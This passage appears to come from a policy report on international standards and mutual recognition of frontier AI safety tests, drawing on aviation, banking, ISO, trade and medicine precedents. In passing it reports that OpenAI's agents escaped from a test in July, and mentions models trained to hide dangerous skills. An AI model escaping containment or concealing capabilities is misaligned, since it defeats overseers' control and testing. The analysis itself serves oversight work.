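Who has a say depends largely on the forum. Governments vote in a treaty organization, while supervisors agree among themselves in a committee such as the Basel Committee. In a private body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one national standards institute represents each country, and companies supply many of the experts. A and B might limit the standard to biological and cyber capabilities, and they would have to decide whether it covers a developer's internal tests. The drafters can then prescribe a result, such as keeping agents off the internet during a cyber test, or a method of achieving it.

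Few international standards bind companies directly, so each state has to copy the standard into its law, refer to it in a statute or make it a condition of government contracts. One body must then check whether the state has adopted the standard, and another must check whether companies obey it. Both have to update their checks when the standard changes.

### Aviation: adoption by vote, with a right to differ

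The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO says it manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and that a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. States commit to conform to a standard, but only to try to conform to a recommended practice.

The Polish Civil Aviation Authority describes how ICAO adopts a standard. A technical body, usually the Air Navigation Commission, examines the proposal and sets up working groups if it needs them. States and international organizations comment, the Commission reviews the text again, and ICAO's Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. States have at least three months to comment on the draft and another three to object after adoption. The text takes effect unless a majority of all members register disapproval, and a state that doesn't respond is counted as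 accepting it. With 36 states on the Council, 24 can adopt a standard, and 97 member states would have to object to stop it.

Members accept this because they keep a right to differ. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, a state that cannot comply with a standard, or prefers a different rule, must notify the organization. If the standard has been amended, the state has sixty days to do so. The Convention also obliges members to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates, but only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. This shared minimum makes recognition possible, and a state that falls below it risks losing recognition of its certificates.

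Notification has worked badly. In 2013, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* called the situation "far from satisfactory". Most states that failed to notify had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52 percent of the states that ICAO had audited had no formal training program for the staff involved. The annexes to the Convention changed so often that states struggled to keep up. Some states also read the same provision differently, partly because of translation and partly because newer standards prescribe a result without a method. ICAO added to the delay. In some cases its printed lists of differences, which it was already moving online, appeared on average 22 months after an amendment became applicable. With a similar lag in AI, B might have learned in July 2026 how A's rules had differed in September 2024.

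An international standard can take years to come into use after it is adopted. For example, ICAO developed a new distress system in response to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014. Its central requirement is that new large aircraft automatically transmit their position when in trouble. The Council adopted this requirement in 2016, with a start date of January 2021. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the date was postponed to January 2023 after a survey of state and industry readiness. According to ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, the Council moved the date again in July 2022, to January 1, 2025. In a letter to its members, ICAO cited the pandemic's effect on certification and aircraft deliveries. Even so, ICAO learned that some manufacturers would miss the new date, and several states prepared exemptions.

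The states wrote the rule within two years of the second accident and needed almost nine more to apply it. A rule on AI testing would not have to wait for new aircraft equipment, so applying it should take less time. It could still take long if the rule requires secure laboratories or outside evaluators that don't yet exist. In 2022 the United States, with Thailand's support, told ICAO that some start dates had been unachievable from the outset. It suggested issuing immature requirements as recommended practices first, or dividing a broad standard into narrow ones with staggered dates, and drafters of an AI standard could do both.

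### Banking: no legal force, but public grades

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision works without a treaty. It brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. The members agree on a text by consensus, and each then implements it through its own legislature or regulator.

The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital means mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Supervisors had worried that any country acting alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. The United States and the UK broke the deadlock by agreeing on a common approach in January 1987, and the prospect that two large financial centers would apply it to foreign banks encouraged the others to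 join. The committee has since rewritten the standard several times.

| Standard | Starting point | Text adopted | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft distress tracking | March 2014, loss of flight 370 | 2016 | January 2025, with some exemptions |
| Basel I | January 1987, US–UK agreement | July 1988 | By the end of 1992 |
| Basel II | June 1999, first proposal | June 2004 | From the end of 2006 |
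| Basel III | September 2008, collapse of Lehman Brothers | December 2010 | In stages, 2013 to 2019 |
| Final Basel III reforms | December 2014, first consultations | December 2017 | Planned for January 2022; most of it from January 2025 in the EU and January 2027 in the UK |

Basel II took five years to write in calm conditions. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee produced Basel III in just over two. Fear evidently sped up the drafting, but it did much less to speed up national adoption. Banks lobbied against the final reforms, and each government waited to see what the others would do.

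Since 2012 the committee has used peer review to press members to follow its standards. Experts from other member states compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and publish one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2014 the EU received the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted banks' derivative trades with many corporate customers from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. Foreign supervisors and investors can learn from a bad review where the gaps are, but the committee cannot force a jurisdiction to close them.

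Peer review would be easy to adopt for AI, since it needs a common text and a few dozen experts rather than a treaty. But reviewers need national rules to grade, and Schwab and colleagues found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have no binding AI provision in force. Bank supervisors, by contrast, had extensive powers over their banks long before they had a common standard. A review could start with the EU, South Korea and the American states that regulate frontier developers.

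### ISO/IEC 42001 and the late European standards

AI already has an international standard with outside audits, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to a commentary from the think tank CEPA. Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies since 2025. Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, in some cases for only part of their AI operations.

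The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI risks. The auditor does not measure what a model can do or decide whether anyone should release it. A certified developer could therefore follow its procedures and still let agents escape from a test.

In the EU, a company that follows a European standard formally recognized by the Commission is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver such standards by April 2025. CEPA reports that they published the first standard in July 2026, about fifteen months late, and that it still needed the Commission's recognition. The EU has postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties to 2027 and 2028.

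The new European standard covers how providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, organize and document their quality controls. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but certification to the international standard does not create a legal presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general and lets a company set its own objectives, while the European standard turns specific legal duties into requirements. A company following ISO/IEC 42001 might therefore accept a risk to job applicants that is tolerable to its business but unlawful under the Act. CEPA expects large companies to obtain both certifications and small vendors to struggle with the cost. An international standard should prevent this duplication.

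Neither document would tell B whether a frontier model is safe enough to admit. The European standard concerns high-risk applications, not general-purpose models.

### What a frontier standard would have to contain

Developers have written much of the missing material themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led group, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894.

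The frameworks are more concrete than the standards. They name dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds linked to safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework ties each threshold to a decision to release the model, withhold it or stop development. Microsoft and Anthropic start with a quick assessment and investigate more deeply if they find warning signs, a practice that general standards rarely include. Some frameworks also provide for incident reports, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address, and for outside stress tests, which risk standards seldom mention.

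AI developers' frameworks lack a common scale for risk. Risk standards usually ask how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aircraft designers, for example, must keep the rate of failures that would prevent a safe landing below one per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly describe a catastrophic scenario in words and set a capability level at which it becomes a concern, without estimating its probability. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether thresholds at the same level represent the same risk in different fields, such as weapons and automated AI research. Companies also define thresholds for the same danger differently, and few explain why.

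Merging the two sets of documents would not supply the scale. ISO's standards tell an organization to choose its risk criteria carefully and explain them, so a developer could comply and still set a lax threshold. Engineers can estimate aircraft failures from tested parts and long service records, but nobody has a comparable record for models that might help someone build a weapon, so a precise number in an AI standard would currently be mostly a guess.

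Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a future standard require developers to justify each threshold, connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, define when outside experts must take part, and evaluate risk before and after adding safeguards. Drafters could include these duties in a minimum standard now and add numerical limits once the science supports them.

### Which states should write which standards

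*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (August 2024) proposes dividing the work among three groups of states. It assesses each group by how quickly it can act, how widely others would accept its standards and how much technical expertise it has.

The first group is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in 2024, including the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea. They could move quickly and draw on deep expertise through their AI safety institutes, but other countries might reject the result as a rich states' project. The paper assigns this group the standards that depend on shared values, such as safety thresholds and test methods. The second group adds China, or consists only of the United States and China. It suits standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. The third is the existing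 ISO/IEC committee on AI, which had 39 participating members at the time. Its wide membership gives it legitimacy, but it is slow and its national bodies have little AI expertise of their own. It would handle terminology and the technical formats that let systems work together.

This plan is sensible diplomacy because it follows what each group can agree on, but it fits the dangers less well. Safety thresholds for models that could help someone make a pathogen need to apply in every home state, and the paper assigns them to a group without China. The paper suggests that the small group's drafts could go to ISO later. Basel I began in much the same way, with two states, but those two could offer or deny other countries' banks access to their markets. Most members of the Seoul group have no comparable power over Chinese developers.

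The safety institutes would also need more authority. In 2024, most had no mandate to write standards, including the UK institute, which the paper considers a leader in the field.

### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Government of the Netherlands published. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed. Three EU members signed, but the EU itself did not.

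The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. These commitments could be the start of a single standard for tests.

For safety requirements, the signatories instead promise strict compliance with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. This wording lets a state write its own standard or recognize one from elsewhere, whether an international text, a private standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 or another state's rules. The clause is therefore compatible with a single rulebook, mutual recognition or nine separate regimes, and it does not require any signatory to accept a standard because another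 has recognized it.

If the states carry out both commitments, they may measure models in the same way and still disagree about which results are acceptable. For example, A and B could both find that a model completes 30 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks, but only A might permit its release. This would still be progress for B, which could base its decision on A's test. But the promise of strict compliance means little in states such as Japan and the UK, which have set no binding standard for developers.

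The text treats outside evaluation similarly. One passage calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the developers commit to it only where it is appropriate, proportionate and consistent with existing practices. A company could therefore argue that its current arrangements are enough.

The commitment on shutdown is firmer. Developers promise mechanisms to stop the models they control, including during training and internal use, so it covers the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and OpenAI did not.

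The declaration settles part of a standard's scope but little else. It gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national institutes already cooperate on testing, but does not name a body to draft or adopt the standard. It also sets no deadline and provides no way to check whether governments or companies keep their promises.

### Slow revision, lock-in and shared mistakes

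A standard that takes years to change is poorly suited to AI. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for review in late 2028. ICAO typically takes two years to adopt a rule. At that pace, states that had started work on an AI rule on the day of the Hugging Face intrusion would adopt it in mid-2028. More participants usually mean more delay. Cihon and colleagues point out that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut in the round of trade talks that began in 1986.

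Defenders of a common standard reply that only parts of it need to change quickly. ICAO tries to keep its standards broad and stable and puts technical specifications in separate documents, some of which its Council can approve without consulting every state. ISO committees can also open a revision early. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws should define acceptable behavior and that a technical layer, published in numbered versions, should specify how companies demonstrate it. It also proposes a machine-readable label for each AI system. Governments could require the label when they buy software, as the United States did with lists of software components, without waiting for a treaty. The label would report on bias, energy use and the origin of data, so someone would still have to write the part on dangerous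 capabilities.

Leaving the details to technical documents is a good way to speed up revision, but it gives considerable power to whoever updates those documents. If states agree that no model may give "substantial" help with a weapon, the people who choose the test and the passing score decide what "substantial" means. A small expert group can make these choices quickly, but governments may feel less bound by them.

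An outdated minimum standard also does less damage if states may exceed it, because state B could add a test for a new danger while the other states negotiate. The risk is greater if passing the old test guarantees access to B's market, because B would then have to admit a model it has reason to distrust.

Lock-in is harder to answer. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, because it would occupy the field and block better efforts. Companies might also capture it more easily, since they would have only one place to lobby, but large companies can afford to send people to every forum, while their critics often cannot. Cihon and colleagues mention two ways to keep an institution open to reform: periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless states renew it. Expiry is a dangerous default for a safety floor, since one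 reluctant home state could remove the protection by refusing to renew it. Keeping the old text until a new one replaces it avoids that danger but brings back some of the lock-in.

Negotiators may have to weaken a standard to attract wide membership. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which was weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, though the country later left anyway. For AI, they consider starting with the states whose participation matters most and letting governments sign some parts of an agreement without the others. A developer's home state might then agree to require that models be contained during tests but reject common rules on their release.

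A single rulebook can also spread one mistake to every country that adopts it. Basel I let banks hold no capital against loans to the governments of most rich countries, and EU law kept this treatment for member states' debts in their own currencies. Banks across Europe therefore followed rules that treated Greek government bonds as risk-free, but when Greece restructured its debt in 2012, private creditors lost more than half the face value of their bonds.

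Using several national tests can reduce the chance of missing a danger, but only if the model has to pass all of them. In another illustration with invented numbers, the tests of A, B and C each miss a dangerous capability 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. If all three states insist on their own test, the capability goes undetected in 1 case out of 1,000. With a single shared test, it goes undetected in 100 cases out of 1,000. Under mutual recognition the developer needs only one pass, so if it can find a state whose test misses the capability, the figure rises to 271 out of 1,000. The risk of a shared mistake is therefore a reason to keep separate tests, but a poor reason to prefer mutual recognition to a common standard.

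In practice, laboratories borrow each other's methods, so their tests are not independent and these figures overstate the protection from separate testing. Experts from several countries might also build a shared test that misses less than any national one. A standard could require that shared test and let each state's institute add its own tests, which developers would not see in advance. Companies would then lose some of the savings from a single audit.

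## Recognizing another state's tests, audits and certificates

A state can spare a developer a second audit by recognizing only another state's test results. This is the narrowest form of recognition, and it requires neither a common rulebook nor reliance on a foreign law. Suppose state B excludes any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of tasks related to making pathogens. A laboratory in state A can run those tasks for B and report the score.

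A state that recognizes another state's AI safety tests has to trust that the testing laboratory is competent and won't go easy on a company that matters to the other state's economy. Negotiators have faced the same problem with ordinary goods for decades, and some of their agreements never worked.

### What trade law requires

Article 6 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even when their procedures differ. But this duty applies only if the importing state is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as its own, so the importing state decides. If the exporting state asks for a recognition agreement, Article 6 encourages the importing state to negotiate but doesn't require it to.

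Article 6 mentions that B may want to settle beforehand whether A's laboratories are competent and will remain so, and whether B will accept reports only from laboratories that A has designated.

Laboratories usually demonstrate their competence through *accreditation*. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, typically against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, and reassesses it periodically. Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate each other through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), so B can have some confidence in a laboratory it has never visited. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* stresses that Article 6 specifically recognizes accreditation. The article mentions it only as an example of evidence that states must take into account, so B can still turn down an accredited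 laboratory. Accreditation also shows only that a laboratory carries out a method properly, and the method itself may miss the danger.

Other provisions of the agreement would suit AI. B may test as strictly as it needs to for "adequate confidence", given the risks if a product fails to comply, so it can demand more evidence about a model's work with pathogens than about its work with invoices. B may also carry out reasonable spot checks on its own territory. If a producer changes an approved product, B should reassess only what it must to be confident that the product still complies. This could save a lot of work on models that developers update often, but it is hard to know which dangerous capabilities an update has affected.

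A treaty is only one way to accept foreign results. The indicative list in a WTO handbook (2014) also includes government designation, accreditation, voluntary arrangements between laboratories, unilateral acceptance and the supplier's own declaration. Under unilateral acceptance, B could accept reports from A without asking for anything in return.

It is unclear whether the agreement covers frontier models, because it applies to products and people mostly use these models as online services, which come under a separate WTO treaty. An AI agreement could adopt the rules of Article 6 without settling that question.

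### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement in London on May 18, 1998, according to the copy at GMP Navigator. Under the agreement, an American laboratory could test a radio against European rules for export to Europe, and a European laboratory could do the reverse. The Trade Compliance Center's *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* rules out "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations", so neither side had to accept the other's rules. The annexes for individual sectors could set a transition period in which regulators built confidence in each other's assessors.

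The treaty lists six of these annexes, according to the copy from NIST, the American standards agency (*Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, 1998), and their results were very different.

| Sector | What the assessor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Measures how a device behaves on a network or radio band | In operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Measures whether a device's electrical noise disturbs others | In operation |
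| Recreational craft | Checks boats against construction rules | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | Checks for shock and fire hazards | Suspended by the EU |
| Medicines manufacturing | Inspects factories | Original annex never operated; replaced in 2017 |
| Medical devices | Reviews quality controls and some products | Never fully in operation |

The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility stayed in use for decades. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 69/2019* (2020) added a European laboratory to the list for electromagnetic compatibility, and the committee's *Decision No 74/2021* (2022) dealt with the list for telecommunications. These decisions show that the system operated, but not how accurate the laboratories were or how much money exporters saved.

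In both sectors, laboratories measure physical quantities with standard instruments, and a wrongly approved device usually causes interference rather than deaths. Private laboratories already did much of the domestic testing, so the regulators could accept foreign reports without changing much about how they supervised companies.

The electrical safety annex required more of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under American rules, many electrical products used at work need approval from a laboratory that OSHA has recognized. European authorities expected OSHA to accept the laboratories they designated, but OSHA insisted on examining those laboratories under its own program. The EU eventually suspended the annex.

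The two sides also disagreed about whether products needed independent tests. The European Commission asked OSHA to let manufacturers of certain products declare for themselves that they had met the rules. OSHA sought public comments on the idea in 2008 and rejected it in December 2010. It wanted an independent laboratory to test products before they were sold, whereas European authorities check them once they are on the market, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*.

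AI regulators could easily have the same dispute. Illinois requires an outside evaluation, while most of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted allow developers to assess themselves. A state that insists on outside evaluators would gain little by recognizing tests from a state that allows self-assessment.

The failures in medicines and medical devices were due more to the number of foreign authorities involved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to assess the inspectorates of fifteen EU member states. It had not finished when the transition period ended in 2001, so neither side could rely on the other's factory inspections.

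Draft press guidance on the mailing list presented the agreement as a "balanced package". Trade officials had reason to balance one side's export gains in one sector against the other side's gains in another, but each regulator still had to trust the foreign assessors in its own sector. Successful recognition of radio tests gave the FDA no reason to trust a foreign drug inspector. An AI agreement that bundled cyber tests with biological tests could stall for the same reason.

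The United States and the EU later made a separate agreement on certificates for marine equipment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) presented the agreement, which took effect in 2004. This was an easier case because both sides already followed the same international conventions on ship safety, so a certificate from one meant nearly the same thing to the other.

### Medicines: watching the inspectors at work

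The second attempt at recognizing medicine inspections began with the FDA and the EU assessing each other's inspectorates. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and in 2014 the agency began to observe the EU's audits of its own members, in which inspectors from two countries examine the inspectorate of a third. FDA staff first observed an audit of Sweden by British and Norwegian inspectors, and by March 2017 they had observed another thirteen audits.

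The new annex took effect on November 1, 2017. By then, the FDA had found the inspectorates of eight of the EU's 28 member states capable, including those of France, Italy and the UK. It added others as it finished assessing them and recognized the last, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019. European importers could then stop retesting batches of covered medicines made in the United States. The last recognition came about five years after the first observed audit and 21 years after the original agreement.

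The annex limits what each side has to accept. It covers whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, such as keeping equipment clean and records accurate, but each regulator still decides whether to approve a medicine. The annex initially excluded vaccines and products made from blood plasma. Each side also kept the right to inspect a factory itself.

The agreement worked because it added countries one at a time. The FDA could start relying on French inspections without waiting for Slovakia, and Slovakia had an incentive to prepare. An AI agreement could likewise begin with two or three institutes and admit others once they passed the same assessment.

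AI evaluators have less experience than drug inspectors had, which weakens the comparison. Drug inspectors had visited thousands of factories over several decades and largely agreed on what a dirty one looked like. Few AI evaluators have tested more than a few dozen frontier models, and they still disagree about methods. Observing a foreign team would help B judge how carefully the team works, but not whether its methods would detect a danger nobody has seen before.

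### Common Criteria: limiting what members must accept

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and operating systems. An accredited laboratory tests a product against specified security claims, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. About thirty states have agreed to accept each other's certificates. Some of them accept certificates without issuing any, a role that could suit a host state that has no laboratory for frontier AI.

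Evaluations come in seven assurance levels. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more deeply, which does not necessarily make it more secure. At the lowest levels, they work mainly from documents and tests of the product's behavior. At the highest, they also need detailed design material and formal mathematical arguments.

In 2014 the members lowered the arrangement's general cap on recognized certificates from level 4 to level 2. They still recognize certificates up to level 4 if the evaluation follows a detailed profile for that type of product, written jointly by experts from several countries. Such a profile leaves laboratories less room to interpret the standard differently. A smaller group of European states recognizes each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards, where they have built up shared expertise.

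Members also monitor each other's certification bodies, partly by following real evaluations. They may refuse to rely on a certificate for systems that protect classified information. Each certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration, so it may be weak evidence about the version a customer installs a year later.

For AI, the cap is the most useful part of the arrangement. It lets states accept a foreign laboratory's work on a standard set of hacking tasks even if they disagree about whether the laboratory can judge a model's capacity for deception. A low cap reduces the benefit for developers, who must repeat the more difficult and expensive evaluations, but mistakes are also most likely in those evaluations.

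### A procedure for frontier AI

A and B should first define the test in enough detail for two laboratories to run it the same way. Besides the tasks, they need to specify the model version, whether its safeguards are on, which tools it may use, how much computing power and time it gets, and who grades the answers.

The number of attempts a test allows can by itself change the result. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt has a 5 percent chance of seeing the model succeed. A laboratory that allows 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one success, and one that allows 100 has a chance of over 99 percent. Attackers can usually try many times, so a test that allows one attempt may be badly misleading.

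*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the numerical test limits in the technical document that supports China's rules for generative AI. Developers must assemble at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A foreign laboratory could easily apply those limits, but if each developer writes its own questions, two models with the same score may have faced tests of very different difficulty.

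Once they have a test, A and B have to accredit the testers. For frontier AI, accreditation should cover a tester's independence from the developer, its expertise in the relevant danger, and its computer security. If the test questions leaked, developers could train their models on them, and a leak of the model itself could be much worse. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government appoint an expert group to license companies that test whether models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The group would begin with a general principle, such as high confidence that a model resists the best available attacks, and work out stricter criteria as it evaluated the first applicants. That seems realistic while the science is young, but A's and B's groups could interpret "high confidence" differently.

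The laboratories should then test the same models in parallel before either state relies on the other. A reliable comparison needs many models, but there are few frontier models. If two laboratories reached the same verdict on all ten models they tested, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They could enlarge the sample with older models and with models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a dangerous skill. Laboratories in other fields do something similar when an organizer sends all of them the same prepared sample. Because the organizer knows the right answer, the exercise also reveals mistakes that all the laboratories make.

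When the laboratories compare results, they need to separate real disagreement from chance. Suppose A's laboratory finds that a model completes 16 tasks out of 100, while B's finds 24. Under its limit of 20 percent, B would admit the model on the first result and exclude it on the second. If each laboratory drew its own tasks from the same large pool, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in six. With 1,000 tasks each, the same gap in percentage points would almost certainly mean that the laboratories worked differently. A recognition agreement should therefore set the number of tasks required and the procedure for scores close to the limit. B might require a further test for any result between 15 and 25 percent.

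A and B can then limit which tests they recognize. They might start with cyber tasks that a computer can grade by checking whether the model obtained a hidden file. Recognition of biological tests could wait, because these often depend on experts to judge whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory.

The cap could also depend on what A finds. B could accept any finding that a model is dangerous, but ask for more evidence before accepting that one is safe. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could lead to deaths, whereas wrongly flagging a safe one means another round of tests for the developer. There was less reason to make this distinction in the agreements on goods, which were mainly meant to ease trade.

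Finally, B should keep checking. Drug regulators can sample from thousands of factories, but a developer may release only a few major models a year. If B fully retested one model in five, it might check a given developer only once every year or two. B would probably do better to repeat a small part of every evaluation, using tasks that neither the developer nor A's laboratory had seen.

### Rehearsals by the AI institutes

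The international network of AI institutes has already tried parts of this procedure. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. The purpose was to find out whether institutes could work together on tests, and none of the tests measured a dangerous capability.

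The second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, covered ten languages, including English, French, Swahili and Telugu. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. Another AI model also graded the answers, and its agreement with human reviewers varied.

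By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyberattacks. The participants ran existing public tests on both open and closed models. They were more interested in problems with the method, such as how to grade an agent that takes many steps, than in the models' scores.

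None of these exercises appears to have measured how often two institutes reach the same verdict when they test the same model in the same way, which is the figure a recognition agreement needs most. The second exercise could not easily measure this, because different institutes handled different languages. If the French and Korean results differed, the cause could be the language, the translation or the tester. Two institutes would have to test in the same language independently to separate these causes.

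The need for comparable evidence is widely accepted. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, call for countries to coordinate evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. Their report for the World Internet Conference lists contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and from the British Standards Institution. It also assesses 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and finds most of them stronger in institutions than in evaluation and verification. Many states could therefore sign a recognition agreement without having a laboratory whose results other states would want to accept.

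### Unequal access and secret results

The first two exercises used models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, were available for download, so institutes in different countries could examine the same models. The most capable models are usually closed, and their developers decide who gets what access. An institute in the developer's home state may get a version without safeguards weeks before release, while a foreign institute gets only the public version.

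Both laboratories could do good work and still get contradictory results if one tested the model with its safeguards on and the other with them off. The model might complete 24 percent of B's pathogen tasks without safeguards but only 2 percent with them, because it would refuse nearly all of the tasks. The lower score shows how well the safeguards worked on the day of the test, and the higher score shows what someone might be able to do if they stole the model or got around its safeguards. An agreement has to specify which score B's limit applies to.

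Secrecy may prevent B from learning how A reached its result. The American order of June 2026 provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of models. B might hear that a model had crossed a threshold without seeing the tasks, the scores or the threshold. The American directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models could also keep B's experts from repeating the test. Trade law would not help B much, because the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which contains the rules on technical barriers, lets members withhold information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests.

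States have legitimate reasons to keep some of this material secret. A detailed report on how a model helped its testers make a pathogen could help others make one. A could publish the verdict and the general method, give B's supervisor a confidential report, and keep the full records in its own secure laboratory. B's experts could inspect them there and watch some of the tests, as FDA staff watched European auditors. This would work only for states whose experts A is willing to admit.

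Existing agreements between institutes fall well short of mutual recognition. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) sets out plans to exchange information on evaluations and support interoperable standards for them. It does not authorize sharing classified, sensitive or protected material and creates no legally binding duties. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes another memorandum, from May 2026, under which the British and Australian institutes will share research, develop good evaluation practice and possibly exchange staff. Neither text includes a promise to accept the other country's results.

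### The AI Act and foreign assessors

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do the work of a European *notified body*, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. The foreign body's home country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include independence, competence and confidentiality.

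Recital 127 explains the purpose of the provision but creates no duty. It links the provision to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 127*, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and in particular pursue mutual recognition agreements. Under such an agreement, the foreign assessor would apply EU law, not its own country's.

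Article 39 would be of little use for frontier models, because the Act does not require a notified body to approve a general-purpose model. Notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, and the Act lets providers of most such systems outside biometrics do the assessment themselves. An agreement under Article 39 might help a company that sells facial recognition in Europe, but it would not let an American or Japanese institute clear a model for systemic risk.

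Foreign evaluators can take part in the EU system in other ways. The European AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and the code of practice asks developers to use outside evaluators in many cases. Even without a treaty, the Office could consider a report from a competent foreign laboratory. But it would not have to accept the report's conclusion, so the developer might still face another test. To assure developers that a foreign test would be enough, the EU would need a separate arrangement for general-purpose models.

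### The UK–Canada partnership

In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security they first announced in May 2024. In their statement, the governments say they will work together on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices" and identify areas for common international standards (St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026). They also plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore coordinated evaluations.

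This comes close to the first steps of the procedure, since two laboratories need compatible standards before they can compare results. But the phrase refers to recognizing security practices. It does not commit Canada to accepting British test reports or giving British certificates any legal effect. The statement does not specify any test, accreditation rule or deadline.

The UK and Canada can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada may therefore learn both that the UK's institute is worried about a model and why. Japan, South Korea and most EU states would need another channel. If recognition depends on access to secret evidence, it may spread first among intelligence allies, whether or not they have the best laboratories.

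If the UK accepted Canadian test results, the legal benefit would be small at present because the UK has no binding testing duty to waive. Accepting them could still save companies a second voluntary evaluation and free the institutes to test more models. The two governments could begin with a pilot in which both institutes test one closed model under the same access conditions and exchange results only after both have finished.

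### Several states, one private regulator

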